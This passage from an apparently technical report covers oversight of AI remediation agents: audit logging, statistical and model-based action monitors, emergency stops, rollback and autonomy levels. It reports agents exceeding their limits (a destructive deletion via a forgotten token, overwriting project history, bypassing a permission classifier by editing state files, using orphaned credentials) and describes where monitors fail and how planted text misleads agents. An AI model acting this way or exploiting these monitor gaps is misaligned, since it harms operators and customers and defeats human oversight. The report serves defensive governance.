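The list also needs engineering knowledge that an ordinary IT policy lacks. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) requires each request to specify the equipment, the operation, its preconditions, the expected effect and the conditions that must stay true throughout. The system separates a confirmed mismatch, such as the wrong software version, from a fact it can't read, such as a missing unit of measurement. Irreversible writes, repeated retries and violations of high-risk limits can all trigger a handover to a person.

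Refusing an unknown action is also less safe in a plant than in a web shop. If the agent asks to close a valve before a tank overflows and the policy refuses, the tank keeps filling. The plant therefore needs safety equipment that works without the agent and that the policy cannot block. Koutidis and colleagues tested their design only on ordinary computers and web telemetry, so its use with real controllers remains a proposal.

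## Monitoring agents, stopping them and undoing damage

Some harmful repairs will pass every check, because no rule covers them or because a reviewer believes the agent's explanation. The web shop then needs a record of what the agent did, and ways to notice the harm, stop the agent and restore what it changed. All four have to be ready beforehand, because an engineer can't reconstruct an action that nobody recorded or restore a database from a backup that the agent has deleted.

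The rollback at 02:10 is one such repair. An attacker uses a planted username to blame the afternoon's release for failed checkouts, and rolling back the release reopens a security hole. The agent's permissions allow the rollback, and so does the shop's policy if the developers forgot to mark the release as a security fix.

### What to record

To reconstruct the rollback, an investigator needs six things:

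| Record | In this case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The alert and log entries the agent read, with their sources | Whether an outsider could have written the evidence |
| Stated reason | "The new release causes the failed checkouts" | What the agent claimed at the time |
| Identity | The agent, acting for the web team's lead | Whose authority it used |
| Permission decision | The rollback rule allowed it; the release had no security mark | Whether the rule or its facts were wrong |
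| Command | The exact command, its targets and the time | What ran, and where |
| Effect | The version on each server before and after | What someone has to undo |

Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent runs through a monitor and found that the agents' ordinary logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. On a benchmark of failures involving several agents, the best of three early methods correctly identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases.

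Google requires its agents to log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons and their confidence, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. These logs are useful, but a model can misreport what it read or why it acted. A reason recorded before the action is better evidence than one given afterwards, as happened at PocketOS, because the model can't yet fit it to the outcome. It is still the model's own account, though, so Shah and Kathrotia have ordinary code write the record.

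They tested this on 240 runs, half of them normal and half with a planted fault such as a reused approval or an incomplete rollback:

| What the software recorded | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard activity log | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Every transfer of information, with sources and approvals | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

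Removing the links between each piece of information and its source lowered the last figure to 48.3%. The planted faults closely match what the fuller record was designed to capture, so 98.3% is probably too high for faults nobody anticipated. Delay and storage are poor reasons to leave anything out, since the median delay per record was under a tenth of a millisecond and a thousand records took up about half a megabyte, not counting the full texts they point to.

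### Where to keep the record

An agent can edit or delete a log stored on a server it administers, or lose it by rebuilding the machine. The organisation should keep the log in a separate account that the agent's identity cannot access, and software outside the model should write the entries.

Shah and Kathrotia also chain the entries together by including in each one a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the contents) of the previous entry. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. An intruder who controls the storage could recalculate the hashes in every later entry, so the shop should regularly copy the latest hash somewhere else.

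Such a chain can reveal tampering, but it can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. An attacker may also flood the recorder with events or steer the agent onto a route that nobody logs. The record also needs protection because it may contain customers' details. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping full texts in an encrypted or access-controlled store and only fingerprints in the chain.

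### Statistical models of normal behaviour

Zhang and colleagues argue that companies should monitor AI applications much as security teams monitor laptops and servers, with software that detects suspicious activity and helps them respond. One of their measures converts each input into a list of numbers representing its meaning, calculates its distance from clusters of everyday inputs, and raises an alarm if it is far from all of them. Simpler measures count invisible characters or check whether one document keeps appearing in unrelated searches.

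The shop could apply the same method to its agent's actions, using their number, type and targets. Suppose the agent makes 12 repairs on an average night, each independent of the others. By chance, it will make 20 or more on about 2% of nights (using the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events). An alarm set at 20 would go off about eight times a year with nothing wrong. Real repairs come in clusters, because one outage can need several, so there would be more false alarms than this.

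Papapanagiotou and colleagues report a similar problem with conventional telemetry. Anomalies in the measurements often don't affect users, and a feature launch can look like a failure.

Zhang and colleagues' position paper gives no basis for assuming a particular error rate. How quickly monitoring detects unusual activity depends on what it measures. Software can compare one command with past commands almost at once, but an unusual nightly total appears only after many repairs have run.

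A statistical monitor is good at catching an agent stuck in a loop of restarts. It would probably miss the rollback at 02:10, since rollbacks are normal. It might also flag a correct repair of an unfamiliar fault, and companies buy these agents partly to handle such faults.

### Language models that judge each action

A second model can judge whether an action fits the task. The best-documented example in commercial use is the automated approval in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

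1. Actions that only read data, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without a check.
2. For other actions, such as shell commands, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and answers with a single yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If it blocks the action, the model looks again and reasons step by step before giving a final answer.
4. A blocked agent gets the reason and can try something safer.

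The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower check reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the request did not clearly give.

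Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the same system on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as restarting "unhealthy" services without saying exactly which ones. The results were much worse:

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real use by its staff | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, artificial attempts at data theft | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
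| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the classifier judged | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |

Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so they say their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

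The service restarts are the part of the test most relevant to remediation. The classifier blocked 13 of 40 permitted restarts and let through three of four forbidden ones. Agents also bypassed the check unintentionally when the proper command was missing, because they edited the files that held the system's state and the classifier does not judge file edits.

That test used a version from the spring of 2026. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings, and reports that the classifier's miss rate on attacks created by Apollo Research, a safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part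 of the gap. Manual approval is also a weak baseline, since users accept 97% of requests.

In one case at Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, where remediation agents do most of their work.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says only that the check may slow tool calls slightly. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a median of 3.2 seconds for a similar check of their own, and 95% of cases took 6.4 seconds or less.

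The Caper system runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace before deciding whether to allow it, so the judging model can check the command's effects. In one task, a routine database migration also deleted three tables. The deletion wasn't visible in the command, but Caper reported that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes and blocked the change.

Wu and colleagues tested 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool. With Claude Code's own classifier, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced it. The report of effects also helped the judge recognise harmless commands. The judge blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the tasks without the report and 1.0% with it.

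A remediation agent would be harder to check this way, because a sealed copy of some files can't show how a firewall change or a restart will affect live customers. The shop would need a realistic copy of the whole system.

### Linking the agent's actions to other alerts

A harmful repair may look ordinary until someone compares it with other events. In the web shop, one system records the rollback, another records the strange username, and a third records an unexpected outgoing connection at 02:20, when the attacker uses the reopened security hole. Software can link the three events by time, server and network address, then raise a single alarm.

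Linking an agent's actions to a security team's alerts requires good records from all the systems involved. In a replay study cited by Shah and Kathrotia, a monitor checked sequences of actions against general rules. It caught most attack chains but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs lacked the approvals and times that would have shown they were harmless. The study did not test linking actions to alerts, and published error rates for that method are hard to find.

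This method takes longer than the others because the software has to wait for the later events. Here the decisive alert comes ten minutes after the rollback, when the attacker is already inside. The alarm can still shorten the intrusion, and engineers can use it to identify which repair to reverse.

### Why most alarms are false

As with the screening proxy, most alarms from even an accurate monitor are false, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, two of them harmful, and the monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises about 100 false alarms and 1.9 true ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. In general, the share of real alarms is

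pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

The company can improve this share by making fewer judgements. If the 10,000 actions belong to 500 incidents of 20 actions each, the monitor could judge each incident as a whole. Alternatively, it could judge only the 200 riskiest actions, such as deletions and firewall changes:

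| What the monitor judges | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 actions | 100 | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| All 10,000, at Anthropic's rates for real use | 40 | 1.7 | 4.0% |
| 500 whole incidents | 5 | 1.9 | 28% |
| The 200 riskiest actions | 2 | 1.9 | 49% |

The last two rows assume that the error rates stay the same and that the harmful actions fall in two different incidents, both among the riskiest 200. Just grouping alarms by incident achieves much less. If the monitor judges each action separately and its errors are independent, an incident of 20 harmless actions has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^20). The company would still have to investigate about 90 harmless incidents a day.

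Risky actions may also be harder to judge. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the false-block rate was 9.2% for low-impact targets and 34.8% for high-impact ones. At the higher rate, the 200 riskiest actions would produce about 69 false alarms, and fewer than 3% of alarms would be real.

The harm done by false alarms depends on what they trigger. If each one wakes an engineer, 40 a day is too many. In Claude Code, the agent usually just has to make another attempt after a false block, and a person becomes involved after repeated blocks. The web shop could handle repairs the same way when there is a safer alternative, but during an outage each extra attempt prolongs the fault.

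### Monitors that read the same false evidence

An attacker's text can mislead a monitor that reads the same input as the agent, just as planted notes misled the models that sort security alerts.

Anthropic hides tool results and the agent's own explanations from its classifier. Hostile text in a file can still mislead the agent, but it can't directly influence the classifier. The drawback is that the classifier can't tell where a value came from, such as whether the agent found the name of a job it tries to cancel in a legitimate list or invented it, when the user never named that job.

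This design suits a coding agent because the classifier can compare each action with the user's request. A remediation agent often has only an alert to work from, with no user request. A classifier that doesn't see the telemetry can't determine whether failed checkouts justify a rollback, so it has to treat all similar rollbacks alike, much as a fixed rule would.

Data from sources the attacker can't write to would help more. The shop could run a test customer, a small program that buys a product every minute from outside. If the attacker causes errors only in his own requests, the test purchases will still succeed, which is evidence against the claim that the release broke the checkout. An intermittent fault could also let test purchases through, so the system should then refer the rollback to an engineer rather than reject it. The release tool's list of changed files is another independent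 source and could reveal the forgotten security fix.

Sources outside the telemetry aren't automatically trustworthy. Google's Detectr, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, finds outages by grouping complaints from support tickets, forums and social media. It catches failures that the usual measurements miss, but outsiders write all of its input.

Fixed rules are harder to subvert than a model because text in a log can't change them. They are the best protection against harms the organisation can define, such as deleting a backup. They don't protect against harms nobody anticipated, which is the main reason to use a model as well.

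### Alarms that come too late

Monitoring after an action can only limit harm that is still growing. Suppose an agent's repair exposes a shop's customer records and a thief copies 50 a second. If the shop takes one minute to notice and another to end the exposure, the thief copies 6,000 records. If it takes ten minutes to notice, the thief copies 33,000.

An alarm helps much less with a deletion that takes nine seconds, as at PocketOS. Even if a model judged the command within 3.2 seconds of its start, the cloud provider would already have accepted it. The same 3.2-second check would have prevented the loss if it had run before the command. Irreversible actions therefore need a check beforehand, while monitoring afterwards is more useful for leaks, loops and repairs that happen in steps.

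The shop can also gain time by slowing the agent down. Suppose it changes one of the ten web servers every two minutes. If an alarm goes off three minutes after the first change, only two servers have the fault.

### Stopping the agent

Google's control system has what Papapanagiotou and colleagues call a "Red Button", which lets engineers pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw every agent's permission to act without approval. The last option is the mildest, since the agents can still investigate and propose repairs.

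An emergency stop has to work outside the agent, because a message telling it to stop is only more text for the model to interpret. The web shop needs to do several things:

- disable the agent's identity at the cloud provider, and check whether tokens already issued keep working until they expire;
- pause the queue of repairs waiting to run;
- stop any helper agents and scheduled tasks that use other credentials;
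- cancel operations that the provider has accepted but not finished, where it allows this.

Some stops should be automatic. Google requires circuit breakers, which halt an agent that acts too often or uses too many resources. Anthropic says Claude Code ends the process after its actions are repeatedly blocked when it runs without a user interface. A remediation agent with the same rule could stop in the middle of a repair at night.

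A half-finished repair can be worse than either the original fault or the completed repair. If an agent stops after rolling back four of ten web servers, customers reach the old release or the new one more or less at random, and any difference in how the two releases store orders could corrupt data. An agent might also open the firewall to test a connection and stop before closing the firewall again.

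A problem caused by a repair may not set off an alert. Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, warn that a partial change, a repeated action or a fallback mode that relaxes policy can leave a service that looks healthy but is unsafe, with too little evidence to recover. An engineer who takes over from the agent needs a list of the steps it completed. For each repair it approves in advance, the organisation should also decide where the agent can safely pause. A normal stop can let the agent reach that point, but if the current step is harmful, the organisation has to cut the agent off at once.

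Stopping the agent too readily is also risky. An outsider who can trigger enough false alarms could get the shop to switch off its repair agent, so somebody has to be on call whenever the agent is off.

### Restarting after a stop

Many agents save checkpoints, copies of their state that they can resume from. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines such systems and finds five recurring kinds of failure. It concludes that restoring a checkpoint correctly does not guarantee a secure recovery, because the facts that justified a stored decision may no longer hold. An approval given at 02:05 may depend on a diagnosis that engineers have since rejected, and the web team lead's delegation may have expired while the agent was stopped.

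Traces of the abandoned work can also remain on the model's server, which may store the results of processing earlier text to save computing time. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which these stored results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the stored results fixed every case. After an attack, the shop should start a new session, check the agent's permissions again and remove any notes the agent saved from the false diagnosis.

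### Undoing changes

A snapshot is a copy of a system at one moment, and restoring it loses everything that happened afterwards. If a shop takes two orders a minute and makes a snapshot every hour, a restore loses 60 orders on average and up to 120. An extra snapshot just before each risky repair reduces the loss if someone notices the damage quickly.

Delayed deletion is the simplest safeguard against an accident like the one at PocketOS. The provider hides the data immediately but erases it later, as Railway now does. This doesn't help if the agent overwrites data instead of deleting it or has permission to skip the delay.

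Isolated backups protect against both. They belong in a separate account where the agent's identity has no rights, and old copies must be kept long enough that slow corruption doesn't leave only damaged ones.

Staged changes leave less to undo. The shop can try a repair on one server first, or hold outgoing messages in a buffer until software has checked them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend feature flags, which are switches that turn off one function without replacing the whole program. They expect simple rollbacks to become riskier as AI tools produce more code, because returning to an older version may also remove dozens of unrelated corrections and security fixes. The rollback at 02:10 removed a security fix that might have stayed in place if a flag had disabled only the new checkout function.

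Restoring a snapshot cannot reverse effects outside the shop's own systems. If the agent wrongly refunds 40 orders, the shop has to ask those customers to pay again. Database engineers call such a corrective step compensation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the policy classify each action beforehand as fully, partly or not at all compensable, and require explicit authorisation for the last group. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that each tool call include a similar label. An untrusted tool could mislabel its actions, so the shop should not accept labels from one.

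Damage is harder to undo when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent starts an extra web server for an online shop and another directs customers to it. If the shop then undoes only the first agent's work, the second agent's change will still send some customers to a server that no longer exists.

Undoing a repair also doesn't undo what others did while it was in place. Reinstalling the afternoon's release closes the security hole, but the attacker may already have copied data or left another way in. The shop has to investigate the ten minutes before the alarm as a possible break-in.

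### How well recovery works

Evidence from real use is discouraging. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) searched public reports on 38 agent systems, mostly coding tools, for cases where someone had used a recovery mechanism in real work. Of 128 reports, 19 described full recovery, 54 partial recovery and 45 failure, and the other ten were unclear.

| Mechanism | Reports | Full recoveries |
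|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs used to diagnose and repair | 25 | 7 |

In one case, a user undid an agent's bad edit and lost their own unsaved work with it. In another, the undo function reversed the main agent's edits but not its helpers'. Logs were the only mechanism with no outright failures, because a saved record let people work out what to repair by hand.

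Hapuarachchi stresses that these are not failure rates. Most of the reports come from public issue trackers, and people rarely file a report when an undo works. AI models also did the initial classification, and only Hapuarachchi checked it. The study found that none of the 38 systems offered compensation for an agent's outside effects, although three research prototypes had tested it. This finding depends less on who files reports.

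Undoing works better in controlled tests, at least for local files. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, which shows an agent how each command changed its files and lets it reverse those changes. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 tasks with hidden harm, and only three of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 tasks where it reversed nothing. The undo function mostly worked when used, so the main weakness was that the agent often failed to notice the damage. Caper, which has a separate model decide whether to undo a change before it becomes permanent, reduced harm from 35.3% to 7.8% of tasks.

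There is less evidence of this kind for cloud operations. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) describes STRATUS, an agent system for running clouds with a safety property that lets it roll back its actions, but the survey notes that evidence for such practices comes mainly from test installations and code collections. *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that papers often claim agents can recover but rarely demonstrate it. It calls for tests that deliberately cause corrupted data, partly completed writes and retries after an agent's authority has expired, then measure how often recovery succeeds, how much is lost and what recovery costs.

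The shop can run a small version of such a test. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure when agents update themselves, and the same applies to the repairs they make. Engineers could stop the agent halfway through a rollback on a copy of the shop's system, restore the database from the isolated backup, and record how long the restoration took and how many orders were missing.

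## Who grants, reviews and withdraws an agent's authority

If a recovery test goes badly, a person has to decide whether the web shop's agent may keep rolling back releases by itself. Software can't make that decision, because a policy engine only applies the rules it contains, and a token can keep working long after everyone has forgotten why the agent needed it.

In May 2026, cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations to register every agent, define who owns its risks, extend its autonomy in stages and reduce it again after failures.

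### From registration to withdrawal

The web shop could turn this advice into seven steps, each of which leaves evidence that an auditor can check:

| Step | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Register the agent | An entry with its purpose, identity, model, tools and credentials | Someone connects an agent and tells nobody |
| Name an owner | One person's signed acceptance of the risk, and a deputy | The owner changes jobs |
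| Set its autonomy level | A list of repairs with conditions for each | One level covers every repair |
| Approve its permissions | Each permission matched to a repair on the list | Somebody grants a broad role to save time |
| Test it | Results on real faults, planted diagnoses and an emergency stop | The model changes and nobody repeats the tests |
| Review it | Permissions used, unused and removed; repairs that did harm | The reviewer confirms whatever is there |
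| Withdraw it | A failed attempt to use its old credentials | Tokens, schedules or saved notes survive |

A change at one step can invalidate the others. If the vendor replaces the model, the old test results describe a different agent, so the shop should test again before it lets the new one act alone.

### Agents that nobody registered

The cyber agencies recommend periodically comparing the register with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't registered. The shop could ask its cloud provider for every identity that changed something in the past month, then look for any that aren't in the register.

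That comparison misses an agent that works under an employee's account. If a developer lends a coding agent his login so it can restart a test server, the provider's list shows only the developer. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains standards for online login, likens this to giving another person your password. NIST's *Back to the Future* reports that lending credentials to agents has quickly become common, and that agents running on employees' own computers make a central register harder to keep.

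The shop can look for employee accounts that issue commands faster than a person can type, or while their owners are asleep. It should also issue agent identities quickly, because developers who have to wait two weeks for one will probably lend the agent their own. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, urges companies to keep an inventory of each agent's owner, access and model. Parnes co-founded a security company and so has an interest in the subject, but such a list takes little effort to keep.

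### Absent owners and growing permissions

The agent's owner should be one named person who understands the shop's systems and may switch the agent off without asking anyone. A shared mailbox is a poor substitute because no particular person has to answer it at night. If the owner leaves, the authority she delegated to the agent ends with her access, and night-time repairs stop unless a deputy takes over. An agent that nobody will own should be reduced to read-only access.

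The owner also shouldn't be the only person who approves the agent's permissions, because change-control rules often require independent approval.

Permissions tend to accumulate because engineers add them under pressure during outages and face no similar pressure to remove them. The cyber agencies describe a fictional purchasing agent whose permissions the company checked only at deployment. Other agents came to trust its output. An attacker who compromised a minor tool in its workflow inherited its permissions and could change contracts and approve payments under a trusted identity.

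The shop can make each emergency permission expire after a week unless somebody renews it. At each review, the owner can also list the permissions the agent has not used for 90 days. Some of these will be for rare repairs the shop still needs. A person can grant those for a single incident, so the agent doesn't hold them all year.

Withdrawing an agent's authority has to include revoking old credentials. NIST warns that an agent may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access, and the agent at PocketOS did its damage with a forgotten token. After the shop retires an agent, an engineer should try its old tokens and confirm that they fail.

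Lowering an agent's autonomy should be easier than raising it. Any on-call engineer could be allowed to move the web shop's agent down a level immediately, while moving it back up would require the owner and an independent approver. NIST and two other US agencies published practices in October 2026 that recommend similar caution about restarts. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, work should resume only when leadership is satisfied with the risk assessment. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that the organisation should first confirm that it has contained the agent. The agencies wrote these practices mainly for companies that train and evaluate agents, but operators can use them too.

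### An autonomy table for the web shop

An autonomy level is most useful when set for one kind of repair, much as Google sets AI Operator's level by the seriousness of the incident. The cyber agencies recommend classifying actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

For the shop, the owner could judge each repair by whether someone can undo it, how much it affects, and how well evidence that outsiders can't write supports the diagnosis:

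| Repair | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | Confidence in the diagnosis | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun a failed backup | Nothing to undo | One background job | High: the backup system reports the failure | Act alone |
| Restart one web server | Yes, within minutes | One server in ten | High: an outside health check fails | Act alone |
| Block an address for an hour | Yes; the block expires | Usually one visitor, but sometimes a whole office | Medium: visitors can cause the failed logins | Act, then report |
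| Roll back a release less than a day old | Usually | Every customer | Medium: test purchases also fail | Act, then report |
| Restart the database | Yes, but orders in progress may fail | Every customer | Medium: several faults look alike | Ask first |
| Install another version of the server software | Yes, but not a break-in that happens meanwhile | Every web server | Low: an outsider may have suggested it | Ask first |
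| Open a firewall rule | Yes, but not the copying of exposed data | Everything behind the firewall | Low: telemetry doesn't show why the rule exists | Ask first |
| Delete a database volume | Not reliably | All orders and customer records | Irrelevant | Never |

Under "act alone", everything the agent does is still fully recorded. Under "act, then report", the owner also gets a message immediately, and someone checks the repair the next working day. "Never" means the agent's role lacks the permission, so even a mistaken approval can't let it delete the volume.

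The last row doesn't depend on confidence, because high confidence can't make up for irreversible harm. The model's own stated confidence shouldn't count either.

The agent's level of authority should drop when the evidence is weaker than the table requires. In the rollback at 02:10, for instance, successful test purchases would move the repair from "act, then report" to "ask first". The policy engine can make this change without input from the agent.

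Some harmful choices look harmless in such a table. The cyber agencies give the example of an agent that disables security updates to keep a server running without reboots. Postponing an update affects little and is easy to reverse, but it leaves a known vulnerability open. The owner therefore needs to consider what each repair leaves undone as well as what it changes.

These levels suit an agent with a good record. A new one should ask before every change.

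### What record would justify promotion

Suppose the agent has made 300 repairs of one kind and none did harm. If the true rate of harmful repairs were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The shop can then be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, provided that future cases resemble past ones and nobody attacks.

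At a dozen repairs a night, the agent takes 25 nights to complete 300 repairs. If none causes harm, the upper bound on its harm rate is about 1%. A 1% rate would still mean one harmful repair roughly every eight nights, which may be tolerable for restarts but not for firewall changes. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean repairs, or 250 nights.

The bound also depends on what the shop counts:

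| Record | Upper bound on the harm rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 repairs, none harmful | 1.0% |
| 300 repairs, one harmful | 1.6% |
| 300 repairs, none found harmful, by reviewers who notice half of all harm | 2.0% |
| 60 incidents of five repairs each, none harmful | 4.9% of incidents |
| 20 rollbacks, none harmful | 14% |

Counting by incident is often fairer because repairs within one incident aren't independent. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) points out that one wrong decision can lead to further wrong actions.

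The last row is a serious problem for a small company, which would take almost six years to collect 300 rollbacks if it needed one a week. It could use the vendor's results from other customers, but their systems may differ. For rare repairs, the company has to rely mainly on narrow conditions and a tested way to undo the repair, and accept a looser bound only where the possible harm is small.

The approval stage can also make an agent look better than it is. If an engineer approves 300 good proposals and refuses ten bad ones, the organisation sees only 300 harmless repairs, even though the agent would have done harm ten times. Any decision to give the agent more authority should therefore depend on every proposal it made, graded by someone who doesn't simply copy the approver's decision.

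Google's method comes closest to this. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe three grades of test data: labels that software assigns by rules of thumb, labels calibrated against expert judgement, and labels that experts have verified. When an engineer ends an incident, the system suggests a description of her repair, which she accepts, corrects or rejects. Each night, Google tests its agents on recent incidents. An agent moves from L2 to L3 only for well-defined cases, and only after sustained, statistically significant success against the expert-verified data. Google publishes no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how strict the standard is.

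An agent's record on ordinary faults puts no upper limit on how often an attack would succeed, because the attacker chooses the case. The shop needs separate tests with planted diagnoses, though even these give limited assurance. The cyber agencies say that existing evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". A promotion should therefore come with limits on how often and how widely the agent may act. After one harmful repair, that kind of repair should return to "ask first" until someone has explained what went wrong.

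### How the frameworks compare

NIST has the most projects under way but the least finished material on agents. The National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that NIST launched the initiative on 17 February 2026, with consultations open on agent security and agent identity. The identity paper, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), consists mostly of questions, such as how a company might identify agents among its other systems. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the aim as tracing each action to the agent that took it and then to the person who delegated the authority.

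In October, Booth and three colleagues published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which sets out ten principles drawn from more than 600 responses. According to Biometric Update's article *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own traceable identity, and the organisation should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, and a practical guide is still to come.

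NIST also plans overlays, which adapt its SP 800-53 controls to particular kinds of AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists one for single agents and one for groups of agents, but more than a year after the first concept paper, only an outline for predictive AI is available. (The project was renamed in October 2026 because an executive order tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Federal agencies must follow SP 800-53, but NIST's agent initiatives are not binding on anyone. The law firm Pillsbury notes that such frameworks still often influence what supervisors expect and what customers write into contracts.

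OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The 2026 edition includes hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges and cascading failures, all of which can affect a remediation agent. It extends least privilege to "least agency", meaning that a company shouldn't give an agent more autonomy than its task needs. The list is a good source of test cases, but each company still has to decide how much protection is enough.

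Singapore's government launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as guidance for organisations, and the law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it a best-practice guide. The framework's first step is to assess and limit risks before deployment. An update on 20 May added advice on agents from other companies and on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. It also added case studies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). These show how companies applied the advice, but not whether they had fewer incidents.

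ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 for managing AI across an organisation. It requires a policy, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by management. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard. Certification shows that the company has a system for making decisions about AI, but not that an agent's permissions are narrow.

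| Framework | Access | Approval | Logging | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's identity principles | Minimal, temporary and revocable | A person, when the stakes rise | A tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter | Nobody |
| OWASP's Top 10 | Least privilege and least agency | A person, for high-impact actions | Records of actions and tool use | Nobody |
| Singapore's framework | Limits on tools and on what the agent can affect | Checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Logs and continuous monitoring | Nobody |
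| Joint guidance of the cyber agencies | A register, minimum permissions and temporary credentials for high-impact actions | A person, for high-impact actions | Full logs that the agent can't write to | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whatever the company's risk assessment calls for | Defined roles, with no rule for single actions | Event logs at the stages the company chooses | Companies that seek certification or agree to it by contract |
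| Google's operations model | A separate identity with access on demand | A person at L2, software at L3 | A complete and unalterable record | Google's own teams |

None of these frameworks comes with a measurement of its effect on harmful repairs. Google's figures for faster mitigation concern tools that help people diagnose faults, so they don't measure the effect of Google's autonomy rules. The frameworks draw on sound security practice, and tests support some of their individual controls, but a company that adopts one can't predict how many incidents it will avoid.

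The cyber agencies and Google agree on separate identities, narrow permissions and good records, but differ on how far autonomy should go. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would rule out an unattended rollback of a live checkout, and might rule out any agent on production systems. Google intends its levels to lead from human approval towards greater autonomy. It can pool evidence from thousands of incidents and has built its own control system around the agent, so a company without either should stay closer to the agencies' position.

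### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act is legally binding, but its strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. A remediation agent fits that description only if the infrastructure is critical and the agent is intended as a safety component.

For critical digital infrastructure, the Act's recitals (its explanatory introduction) refer to a list in another EU directive. The list includes cloud computing, data centres, internet exchange points and public communications networks. An ordinary web shop isn't on it, although its cloud provider may be.

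The recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property. They give fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example and exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent that shuts down overheating equipment in a data centre is therefore probably high-risk, while one that restarts a customer's database probably isn't, even at a large cloud provider.

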